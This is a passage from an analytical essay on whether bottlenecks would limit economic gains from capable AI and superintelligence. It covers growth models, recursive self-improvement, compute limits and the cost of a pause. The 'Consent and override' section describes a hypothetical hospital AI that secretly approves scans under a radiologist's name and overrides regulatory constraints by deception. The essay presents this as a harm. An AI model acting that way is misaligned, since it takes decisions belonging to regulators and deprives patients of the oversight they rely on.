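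### Customers who want a person

People value some services, such as Baumol's horn quintet, partly because other people perform them. Therapy, teaching and childcare may be similar for many customers, and chess certainly is. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet spectators still prefer to watch people. Making the machines smarter doesn't change this, because spectators aren't looking for better chess.

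Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how much customers' preference for human workers could limit economic output. They assume that all workers move into the tasks that customers want people to do, and that AI supplies everything else in unlimited quantities. If those tasks are a fraction f of all tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

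| Tasks only people can do | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | about 22,000 times |
| 10% | 32 times | about 2,200 times |
| 25% | 8 times | about 100 times |

They consider a share of 5% to 10% and a σ of 0.7 realistic. Even the smallest increase in the table, eightfold, would be explosive growth if it happened within a decade. They conclude that the preference for human providers is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

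The formula is right, but its inputs are guesses. The share of tasks that people want a person to do could fall as children grow up with AI tutors, or rise as rich people spend more on personal attention. Whatever the share is, it sets the same ceiling for capable AI and superintelligence, as long as both can do all the other tasks.

### New firms and rival countries

Critics of the diffusion argument point out that the economy can change without old firms changing. A new company can design its work around AI from the start, as some factory owners did when they built new factories for electric machines. If it charges much less, it takes customers from the slow adopters. A group of such companies that began with 1% of a market and doubled its share every year would have half in less than six years.

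Retail suggests that doubling for so long is difficult. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, with no shops to protect and no old habits. Thirty years later, online sales made up only about 16% of American retail, because the new firms had to build warehouses and win over customers, and many shoppers like shops. A company that sells only software could grow much faster. But competition is much less effective against legal barriers than against habit and poor management, because a new firm needs the same licences as an old one, and nobody can found a rival air traffic control system.

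Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could slow AI down by limiting the computing power used for training, restricting data, or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. They doubt that such rules would last, because countries compete, and AI's value and military uses would give every government a reason to abandon them. For this reason, they compare AI with nuclear weapons more than with nuclear energy. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up the bans.

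Enforcement would also become harder over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision every nine months. At that rate, in seven and a half years, a system that now needs a thousand large computers would need only one. Governments would have to monitor more and more people to enforce the same restriction. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth but may delay it.

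Their argument depends on how much a country gains by being permissive. Suppose countries that produce a fifth of world output let AI do everything, while the rest keep their rules and grow by 2% a year. If AI lets the permissive countries grow by 5% a year, their output will match that of all the others combined in 48 years. At 30% a year, it will take less than six. A ban that could last a generation while other countries have capable AI might last only a few years if they had superintelligence.

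But a small group of countries might not be able to grow by 30% a year alone, since it would need chips, ores and customers from the others. And most of the rules that Ramani and Wang complain about don't need global coordination. Britain can keep drivers on Underground trains whatever China does, and loses only the savings from driverless trains. England's failure to keep its machines secret is also weak evidence about speed, because the new methods still took decades to spread through Europe. A local rule can last a long time if nobody abroad would gain from breaking it and each voter loses only a little by keeping it.

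### Persuasion

AI could also talk people out of their objections. *AI as Normal Technology* repeats a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

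This result makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It does not quite refute the prediction, because giving to charity costs money but isn't necessarily against the donor's interests. The study tested existing systems, so it also shows that superintelligence is not necessary to beat experts. It is unknown how much more persuasive a much smarter system could be.

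More persuasive AI could make a large difference in private conversations but a small one in politics. A donor can decide alone within minutes, while a change to medical licensing needs votes from legislators who will hear from doctors, patients and insurers, all of whom may have persuasive AI of their own. Persuasion also leaves other obstacles in place. For example, a doctor who has come to trust a program completely may still be liable for its mistakes.

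### Consent and override

A regulator might read the trial results and decide that radiologists need to look at only one scan in ten. Or a hospital's AI might secretly approve nine scans in ten under the radiologist's name. In both cases a radiologist handles 25 times as many scans as at the start, and the productivity statistics are the same. But in the second case the AI has made a decision that belonged to the regulator, and patients who relied on a doctor's judgement no longer have it.

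People consent to removing a constraint when they are entitled to keep it, understand what they're giving up and could refuse. Someone overrides it by deceiving or threatening them, breaking into their systems or making their refusal ineffective. Many people who would welcome removing a constraint by consent would regard overriding it as a serious harm, even if it led to the same cures and growth. Constraints also differ in what they protect. Some paper forms protect only an office's routine, while the checks that exposed flaws in Epic's sepsis tool protected patients.

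Some cases don't fall clearly on one side. Uber started its service in many cities before the law allowed it, then used its popularity to get the law changed. A country that drops its safety rules because it fears a rival makes its own choice, but not a very free one. An AI that persuades voters with accurate evidence leaves the decision with them, but one that invents evidence or exploits a lonely person's trust does not. A useful test is whether the persuasion would still work if people knew what the AI was doing and why.

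The people who can veto a change may not be the ones who lose from delay. Underground drivers can resist automation, while passengers pay for the delay in their fares. Patients who would benefit from a faster rule are not represented at most hearings. A government can pay the drivers to accept automation, and capable AI might help design such bargains. It could probably find many terms that leave everyone better off, but the hard part is often making promises that people will believe.

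Kapoor and Narayanan regard many of these constraints as desirable. They want people to decide how much power an AI system has, however capable it becomes, and they see the slow path from invention to use as a series of chances to choose well. In their May 2026 essay, they concede that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers to use AI, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without doing either.

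Human constraints may therefore hold back the benefits of superintelligence more than its dangers, because a system that waited for people's consent would still face most of the delay described here, while one willing to override them would avoid much of it. If an estimate of the value of superintelligence assumes that all these constraints disappear, it counts some of the worst outcomes, such as those in which a system overrides people, as gains.

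## Whether feedback over time overcomes the bottlenecks

Laws and habits slow each new use of machines, but gains also build on one another. A richer economy can pay for more research and more machines, and better machines can take over more of the research. Economists use growth models to work out whether this feedback eventually overcomes the bottlenecks, and how long that would take.

### Growth from a shrinking list of human tasks

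Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and σ is below 1. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. Suppose machines already produce so much that their tasks no longer limit output, and they then take over half of the tasks people still do. Twice as many people now work on each remaining task. Output doubles if σ is 0, grows 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3, and quadruples if σ is 0.5. The gain is larger when σ is higher because plentiful machine-made goods can partly replace the scarce ones.

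A low σ doesn't stop growth as long as machines keep taking over human tasks. If they take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, output per person grows by about x/(1−σ) a year, even if nothing else improves.

The table shows what this means at three speeds. Jones and Tonetti's simulations begin at the first two, and the third is an illustration. The last column starts from their estimate that people did 19% of all tasks in 2023.

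| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 | Years until people do only 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.4% | About 170 |
| 4% | 5.7% | 8% | About 75 |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | About 15 |

The first row roughly matches the history of American business since 1950, when people did 67% of the tasks. With σ at 0.3, it gives growth close to the 2% the country has had for a century and a half. This is how Aghion and colleagues reconcile two hundred years of automation with steady growth. In their example, machines start with no tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The machine owners' share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there. People do less and less of the work but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are the scarce ones.

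The growth rates in the last row also require enough machines. If factories can't build them at that pace, machines become the scarce input instead.

### What happens at the end of the list

Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines can never do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. An economy could therefore automate nearly everything and become much richer, but end up growing at a quarter of today's pace.

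If machines can do every task, output depends only on machines, which can multiply. Suppose such an economy produces goods worth 40% of its capital each year, reinvests 20% of those goods, and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Its capital grows by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). If engineers make the machines twice as productive, the growth rate rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. Growth keeps speeding up for as long as the machines keep improving, even if the share reinvested stays at 20%.

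In an intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti constructed some examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't. The result depends on how productive machines become at the very last tasks, and there is no evidence about that.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti combine these pieces in a simulation where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. Society spends a constant share of its output on research. New ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to rise eightfold for the stock of ideas to double. Population grows by 1% a year, the economy reinvests 20% of output, and σ is 0.3.

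In the first of two scenarios, AI continues the pattern of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry, so a robot that rewires houses would improve about as fast as computers have.

The latest full text is version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which includes a warning that the numbers may change. Charles Jones showed newer results from the same model, with different numbers, in a talk on 1 May. The table compares both sets of results, on the assumption that his charts mark the same years as those in the paper.

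| Scenario and measure | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past pattern: growth around 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Past pattern: income in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Like computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Like computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Like computers: income in 2040, compared with steady growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

Bayesian Investor, writing in July, also quotes 13% for 2040. He gives σ as 0.2, which on its own would make growth slower, so Jones and Tonetti have presumably changed other numbers.

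In the March version of the fast scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The infinity means that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. In reality, waste heat alone would stop growth on Earth long before then.

Growth in the slow scenario stays slow for a surprisingly long time. Jones and Tonetti ran it three times, once with 3% of tasks always left to people, once with full automation, and once with the human share shrinking towards zero. The three runs end very differently, but their growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. Nobody could tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

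The number Φ measures the strength of the feedback. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1%. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one. Φ is 0.95 for the past pattern and 2.06 for the computer scenario.

The long-run growth rate is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to 1. If the population grows 1% a year, output per person eventually grows Φ/(1−Φ) percent a year, which is 4% if Φ is 0.8, 9% if it is 0.9, and 19% if it is 0.95. So even the "business as usual" economy eventually reaches 19% growth, doubling roughly every four years, but it takes so long that nobody now alive would see it.

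Other economists have made forecasts for the next decade that leave out this feedback. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher under Acemoglu's forecast and about 7% higher under Aghion and Bunel's.

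AI might also have large effects without raising the growth rate. Conversable Economist suggests that the American economy may have needed electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers just to keep growing at 2%. If ideas get harder to find, AI may only keep growth going for another generation. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. He guesses that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that the change may be slow, citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after they finished a desert race that the US military organised in 2005.

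### Whether the last human tasks matter

In Jones and Tonetti's model, any task that machines can't do is a bottleneck, because the production function makes every task essential. Restrepo disputes this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He divides work into bottleneck work, which growth requires, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. Growing food and making electricity are bottleneck work, while live theatre may be supplementary, since an economy can keep growing without more performances.

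He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work, and output then grows in line with computing power. People may keep some supplementary work, and their wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace them. Wages need not collapse, but labour's share of a very large total income falls towards zero.

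Bayesian Investor similarly writes that machines may never replace people in professional sport or in caring for patients with dementia, but that those tasks are not needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire".

I think whether feedback overcomes the bottlenecks depends largely on what counts as growth. If people spend most of their income on human carers and live performance, these activities dominate GDP, and GDP will grow slowly even while factories and power stations double every year. That slow growth matters for predicting how fast measured living standards will rise, but not for predicting how soon humanity could build a sea wall or a fleet of spacecraft.

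Income per person could still rise greatly even if a bottleneck were permanent. By Jones and Tonetti's formulas, with σ at 0.3 and people no better at their tasks than today, unlimited machines would raise it to about 8.5 times its present level if people always kept 5% of the tasks, about 18 times if they kept 3%, and about 85 times if they kept 1%. These figures are on the high side because the calculation assumes that displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks and do them well.

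Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a large gain of this kind means fast growth if it arrives quickly. An eighteenfold rise spread over a century takes growth of 2.9% a year, which is not explosive. Over 25 years it takes 12% a year, and over ten years 34%. Growth would collapse afterwards because the economy would have reached its ceiling, but a decade of growth at 34% a year would still be unprecedented in economic history.

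### Research fields that speed each other up

Coey objects that the Jones and Tonetti model uses one stock of ideas for every task. The objection is especially strong for research, because progress in software helps some fields more than others, and progress in chips helps software a lot.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) treat research as a network of sectors. An advance in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a larger economy funds more research in all of them. In their model, growth explodes if the combined strength of these feedback loops is greater than one.

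Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Neither sector can sustain its growth alone, because each 1% improvement leads to only 0.6% more in the same sector, so the gains shrink each round. But if both improve by 1%, each improves by a further 1.1% (0.6% from its own improvement and 0.5% from the other's), and the gains grow each round.

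This makes explosive growth possible well before machines do everything. In one simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Even that 5% lets every other sector benefit from progress in software.

A bottleneck in such a network weakens one of the links. If a shortage of computing power cut software's effect on itself from 0.6 to 0.4 in the example, the two sectors together would still barely explode, but they would not if it cut the effect to 0.2. A single weak link is therefore less damaging than in a chain, because strong links elsewhere can make up for it.

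The example keeps the links constant, but when σ is below 1, a link weakens as the input behind it becomes plentiful. A network that starts above one can therefore fall below it. If chips are scarce, for instance, the hundredth doubling of software quality helps much less than the first.

Benjamin Jones had already raised bottlenecks in 2021, in his comments on Davidson's report about explosive growth for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Jones and Tonetti describe that report as being about AI that automates the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones's later model of research in effect develops his objection at length. In that model too, the speed of research has no upper limit once machines do every task, so he and Davidson agree on that point. They disagree about how close AI will come to doing every task, and about what the economy gets if AI falls short.

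### When AI improves AI

Feedback is likely to come first in software research, which needs no animal experiments and few machine tools. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues worked out the conditions for this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a company needs to train a model to a given ability. One measure of it is the time needed to train a system as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

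Cunningham and his colleagues ask what would happen if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. If efficiency would grow faster and faster anyway, they call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on two loops. In the first, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Each loop has a strength, which is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency is 1% higher through that loop alone. Acceleration sustains itself if

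strength of the first loop + strength of the second loop > 1

Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.5. In most industries the figure is well below 1, because easy ideas get used up. If the second loop adds 0.3, doubling efficiency multiplies the pace of improvement by only 1.74, so the growth rate falls by 13% and growth gradually dies out. If the second loop adds 0.7, doubling efficiency multiplies the pace by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by 15%.

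This is why full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. The explosion would not happen if each improvement made the next one sufficiently harder to find, although I. J. Good, the statistician who described the idea in 1965, thought it would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines.

The paper ends with a rough estimate of how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been around 9% since companies began to use coding agents. The gap grows with compounding, so a ten-point gain would multiply research productivity by 2.4 at 9% per point and by 4 at 15%.

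I would not put much weight on either number. The 9% comes from what engineers report about their own speed, which people often misjudge, and the 15% depends on several other parameters that outsiders can only guess. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". They see ample evidence that the return has been rising lately, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

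AI can still speed up research when the figure is below the threshold, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people, even though the feedback would die out on its own. If the figure is above the threshold, the loops can still weaken later, so the result might be a spurt of growth that lasts a year or two rather than an explosion.

AI might also improve itself without improving much else, because the feedback loop only requires systems that are good at finding better algorithms. If those systems get no better at running a hospital ward or a mine, AI research could accelerate sharply with little effect on the economy.

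### Computing power as the bottleneck in AI research

The second loop can weaken for several reasons. AI may lack the taste to choose good projects, which would leave people as the scarce input. Companies may run short of good data, although some researchers argue that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, which would remove that limit. The most discussed shortage is computing power, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips however good the idea is.

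In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let a company run more artificial researchers on the same chips. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how well researchers can substitute for the computing power that experiments use. In the table, φ is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when existing algorithms are 1% better, λ is the percentage rise from 1% more research effort, and γ is the weight of computing power in that effort.

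| σ between computing power and researchers | Progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The last condition is much harder to meet than the others. With σ below 1, even unlimited researchers can raise research effort only so far. For example, if computing power accounted for half of a laboratory's research costs and σ were 0.5, an infinite supply of researchers would at most double research effort. For an explosion to follow, progress would have to speed up further progress so much that human researchers could have set off the same explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and human researchers have not set off such an explosion so far.

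Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, therefore imply opposite outcomes. Both are based on 27 yearly observations of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report. It put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

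This matters most for the lower estimate, which is based on the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models. That number is research computing divided by training computing, so the assumption fixes it at a third throughout. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. If the higher estimate were right, accounting for the size of the latest models should not have changed it, but it changed completely. I don't think anyone should change their view much because of either estimate.

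Smaller experiments could ease the shortage of chips, but their model holds the size of experiments constant relative to the full-sized AI model. Researchers rarely test an idea at full scale. If they can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, the chips for one full-scale experiment can run a thousand smaller ones. If better AI could draw equally reliable conclusions from models a ten-thousandth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help in the same way, because they reduce the computing an experiment needs but also let the full-sized model grow.

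*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers only how AI replaces researchers and leaves out experiments and training runs. It estimates that AI automates 60% of the remaining human work each time METR's time horizon doubles. If σ is 0.61, each doubling would then multiply research effort about tenfold, as long as human work was the only limit. At 30%, the low end of the paper's range, each doubling would multiply research effort by 2.5.

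Several gains like that in a row would be hard to miss. Either AI takes over tasks in real laboratories much more slowly than the test results suggest, or something else already limits the research, and computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate. More money can buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop that eases the shortage, but this loop is slow because chip factories take years to build.

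### What the forecasts disagree about

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice what Jones and Tonetti get in their fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the difference to his early date for robots that can do general labour, about 2030, but he also thinks the low σ is why Jones and Tonetti's growth is so slow.

The model allows a rough check. Near the start of a simulation, Φ is approximately

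(growth in what people can do at each task + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

with 0.5% for the first term and 3% for the last. The table shows Φ for both of their starting rates of automation. It is only a guide, since a different σ would also change how the other parameters fit the historical record.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
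| 1.7% (past pattern) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (like computers) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

If the past pattern continues, whether growth ever explodes depends on whether σ is above or below about a third. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3. The other estimates they cite run from 0.4 to 0.7, although those are upper bounds. Nobody can measure σ well enough to say which side of a third it is on. This makes very little difference to anyone now living, because in the simplest version of the model, with Φ at 1.3 and growth starting from 2%, growth takes about 170 years to explode.

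In the table's lower row, growth explodes at every σ, provided that machines eventually do everything. So if AI automates tasks as fast as the computer industry did, a severe bottleneck delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Bayesian Investor is right that the speed of automation matters a great deal, but this counts somewhat against his view that σ is what keeps growth slow.

His own forecast depends on more than early robots. Suppose the fully automated economy described earlier, whose annual output is worth 40% of its capital, arrives in 2030 and its machines then improve by 10% a year. If it reinvests 20% of its output, it grows by about 16% a year in 2040. To grow by more than 30% a year, it would have to reinvest around twice as much or run its machines much harder than firms do now. Binder's factories do both, which is one reason his doubling times are so short.

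Jones and Tonetti describe their two scenarios as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. The slow scenario may well be a fair lower bound, but I doubt the fast one is an upper bound. It applies the fastest automation on record to the whole economy, and people who expect an explosion think AI will automate tasks even faster. A machine that can learn any job would not have to wait for engineers to automate each task separately, as they did in the computer industry. The evidence for such a machine is strong for computer work but still weak for manual work.

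Growth statistics will be a poor guide to who is right, because the paths stay close together for so long. The share of tasks that people still do should differ between the paths sooner. If that share keeps falling by 1.7% a year, it will be about 17% in 2030, and if it falls by 20% a year from now on, it will be about 8%. But Jones and Tonetti had to ask a chatbot for their estimates of the share, and no statistical agency publishes better ones.

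## What superintelligence adds over capable AI

Economists use growth models to estimate how much AI as a whole might benefit the economy, but the models don't show how much of the gain would need superintelligence and how much capable AI would bring anyway. People who think superintelligence would add little usually reason in four steps.

1. Producing anything useful takes inputs other than intelligence, such as experiments, machines, energy and permission.
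2. Those inputs stay scarce however much intelligence anyone applies.
3. Capable AI already gets most fields close to the limit that those inputs set.
4. Superintelligence therefore adds little.

### Whether the premises support the conclusion

Premise 1 is true almost everywhere. Even in mathematics, machines need computing power and people need time to read the proofs.

Premise 2 is true of only some inputs. No machine can make a patient's 52 weeks in a trial pass faster, but companies can build more gear factories, and legislators can repeal a licensing rule. The premise is also ambiguous, because an input may be scarce for capable AI but not for a system that finds a substitute. Anyone who assumes that the input stays scarce for every possible intelligence has already assumed much of the conclusion.

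Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and nothing will ever raise that number. Patients' gains then depend on which 100 drugs the companies choose. The table shows how many of the 100 drugs work in three invented cases.

| Case | People choose | Capable AI chooses | Superintelligence chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI stays far from the limit | 5 | 15 | 80 |
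| Capable AI gets close to the limit | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| People are already close to the limit | 90 | 93 | 95 |

Trials are essential and scarce in every row, yet in the top row superintelligence finds more than five times as many working drugs as capable AI. It adds little in the middle row, but only because capable AI is already so close to the limit, as premise 3 requires.

In the bottom row, superintelligence also adds little, but so does capable AI, because a low limit reduces the value of both. Someone who expects capable AI to transform medicine and superintelligence to add almost nothing must assume a limit far above what people achieve today but still within reach of capable AI. Such fields may well exist, but the existence of bottlenecks is not enough to identify them.

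Drug development doesn't look like one of them yet. Even if capable AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, only about 13 in 100 drugs that enter trials would get through phase 3, which leaves a lot of room for a better judge of drugs. The most that could get through is probably well below 100, because some of what happens in a patient's body may be impossible to predict. Premise 3 is more convincing for the length of a trial, because most of that time is spent waiting.

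The economists' production functions make premise 3 true almost automatically when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is low, but only because they hold the methods for all other tasks fixed. The underlying disagreement is about how many new methods superintelligence would find that capable AI would not.

### Discoveries that capable AI might miss

Supporters of superintelligence see bottlenecks as problems that AI can solve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open a presentation of their growth model with a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics may take longer than software and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. He still expects millions of automated AI engineers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and then to solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating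 everything".

His engineers start out as capable AI, so they might remove some of the bottlenecks before they build anything smarter. The case for superintelligence is stronger if some problems can't practically be solved by running more copies of a capable AI. Suppose one copy has a one-in-a-million chance each year of finding a substitute for some scarce material. A million copies would need about a year on average. If the chance is one in a billion, they would need about 1,000 years, which is too long for most purposes. These estimates assume that the copies' attempts are independent, but copies of one model probably share the same blind spots. If none of them can find the answer, running more won't help.

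In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move for a day and then voted. He won, but it took him 62 moves and, by his own account, more effort than any other game he had played. This suggests that organisation and time can make up for much of a gap in ability, though not necessarily all of it. The crowd also had strong young players to advise it and could use chess programs, so its numbers alone may not explain how well it played.

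The best counterargument is that discoveries seldom depend on one mind. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If either man in each pair had never lived, the world would still have had the idea at about the same time. On this view, capable AI will find most of what superintelligence would find, only later. This is persuasive for ideas just beyond what people already know. But if some useful methods are beyond any human-level mind, however long it works, the historical record would have no examples of them, because it contains only ideas that people were able to find.

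People's judgments of these arguments often depend on which of two views of growth they start from. On one view, human cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technological progress. Once machines surpass it in enough areas, they keep improving themselves, and the economy could double within months or weeks. I. J. Good and Yudkowsky have argued along these lines. On the other view, cognitive ability is one limit among many, because progress also depends on instruments, machine tools, mines and power supplies. For centuries, each generation of tools has helped make the next, so self-improvement is already under way, and growth should stay close to its present pace even after machines surpass people at every cognitive task.

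People who expect many bottlenecks to slow growth point out that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and shared knowledge have changed enormously. They add that world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, although computers were surpassing people at more and more tasks. Some important machines also have little room for improvement. Electric motors, for example, often convert about 90% of the energy they use into motion.

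None of this is decisive. Slower population growth explains part of the fall in economic growth, and until recently computers surpassed people only at narrow tasks. An efficient motor can't be made much more efficient, but that doesn't limit what people can build with motors. Brains have not grown, but far more people now have the time and education to invent things, so the history is also consistent with a shortage of thinking.

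The two pictures also tend to involve different meanings of "intelligence". It can mean the cognitive ability of a single system or the ability to achieve goals in general, with whatever tools that takes. A superintelligence in the broader sense overcomes bottlenecks by definition, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one.

### A century of progress in years

If capable AI would find nearly everything eventually, the value of superintelligence depends on how many years it saves. Benjamin Jones's research model gives a rough estimate of the speedup if we treat capable AI as a tenfold improvement in machine productivity and superintelligence as an unlimited one. With half of today's human research tasks automated, capable AI speeds up research 4.1 times and superintelligence 9 times. With 90% automated, capable AI speeds it up 14 times and superintelligence 225 times.

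The table shows how long a century of progress would take at those speeds. The lower rows add five years for trials and construction that nobody can speed up.

| Human tasks automated | Latency | Capable AI | Superintelligence | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 24 years | 11 years | 13 |
| 90% | None | 7 years | Under half a year | 7 |
| Half | 5 years | 29 years | 16 years | 13 |
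| 90% | 5 years | 12 years | 5½ years | 7 |

With 90% of tasks automated and no latency, superintelligence is 16 times as fast as capable AI. Adding five years of latency reduces that to just over twice as fast. Superintelligence still saves the same seven years, which matter more than the ratio to someone waiting for a cure.

Superintelligence also saves more years when half the tasks are automated than when 90% are. It is only about twice as fast as capable AI in the first case, but capable AI takes so long there that even a modest speedup saves a lot of time.

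The largest gain comes if superintelligence can automate tasks that capable AI can't. If capable AI does half of the human tasks and superintelligence does 90%, a century of progress takes 24 years with capable AI and under half a year with superintelligence. If superintelligence also cut the latency from five years to one, it would save another four years. But latency may recur, and ten successive one-year drug trials would add ten years to every entry instead of five.

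These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation keeps the research model's assumption that all equipment improves along with AI, treats the initial speed-ups as permanent, and ignores slow adoption. Unlimited quality is an upper bound. If superintelligence is only ten times better than capable AI, it saves nine years with half the tasks automated and five years with 90% automated. The table also keeps capable AI at the same level for up to 24 years, which exaggerates the gap unless a ban stops it from improving. It leaves out anything that capable AI would never find.

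### The cost of a pause

A temporary pause costs much less than a permanent ban. Suppose capable AI makes research *a* times as fast, superintelligence makes it *b* times as fast, and a pause postpones superintelligence by *D* years. Capable AI keeps working during the pause and achieves *aD* years of progress, which superintelligence would have achieved in *aD/b* years. The pause therefore delays all later progress by

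D × (1 − a/b)

A two-year pause delays progress by 1.9 years if 90% of human tasks are automated, and by 1.1 years if half are. The delay can never be longer than the pause. A permanent ban adds seven or 13 years to the first century of progress and the same again to the next. It also forgoes any discoveries that capable AI would never make.

For an individual, though, a delay can cause a permanent loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If medicine from superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 20 million more deaths.

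Someone who cares mainly about the distant future would give the delay much less weight. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 100 billion billion times larger in less than 1,600 years, if nothing stops it, so even slow growth would reach physical limits within a few thousand years. A disaster that ended civilisation would matter far more than a decade's delay, which is tiny compared with the millions of years that might follow.

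Economists can compare a delay with a risk of death by using the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones uses this figure to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

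He applies the figure to spending on safety, but it can also help evaluate a pause. Suppose superintelligence would raise output 10% above what capable AI achieves. A two-year delay would then cost the average American about $18,000, which is what that person would pay to avoid a 0.18% risk of death. If the pause also led to 38 million deaths worldwide by slowing medicine, about 0.46% of everyone alive would die. On these invented numbers, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

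The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would improve medicine. If it would prevent 90% of deaths, the threshold rises to about 1.4 points. A pause would be worthwhile only if researchers used the time to reduce the risk.

### Longer lives and GDP

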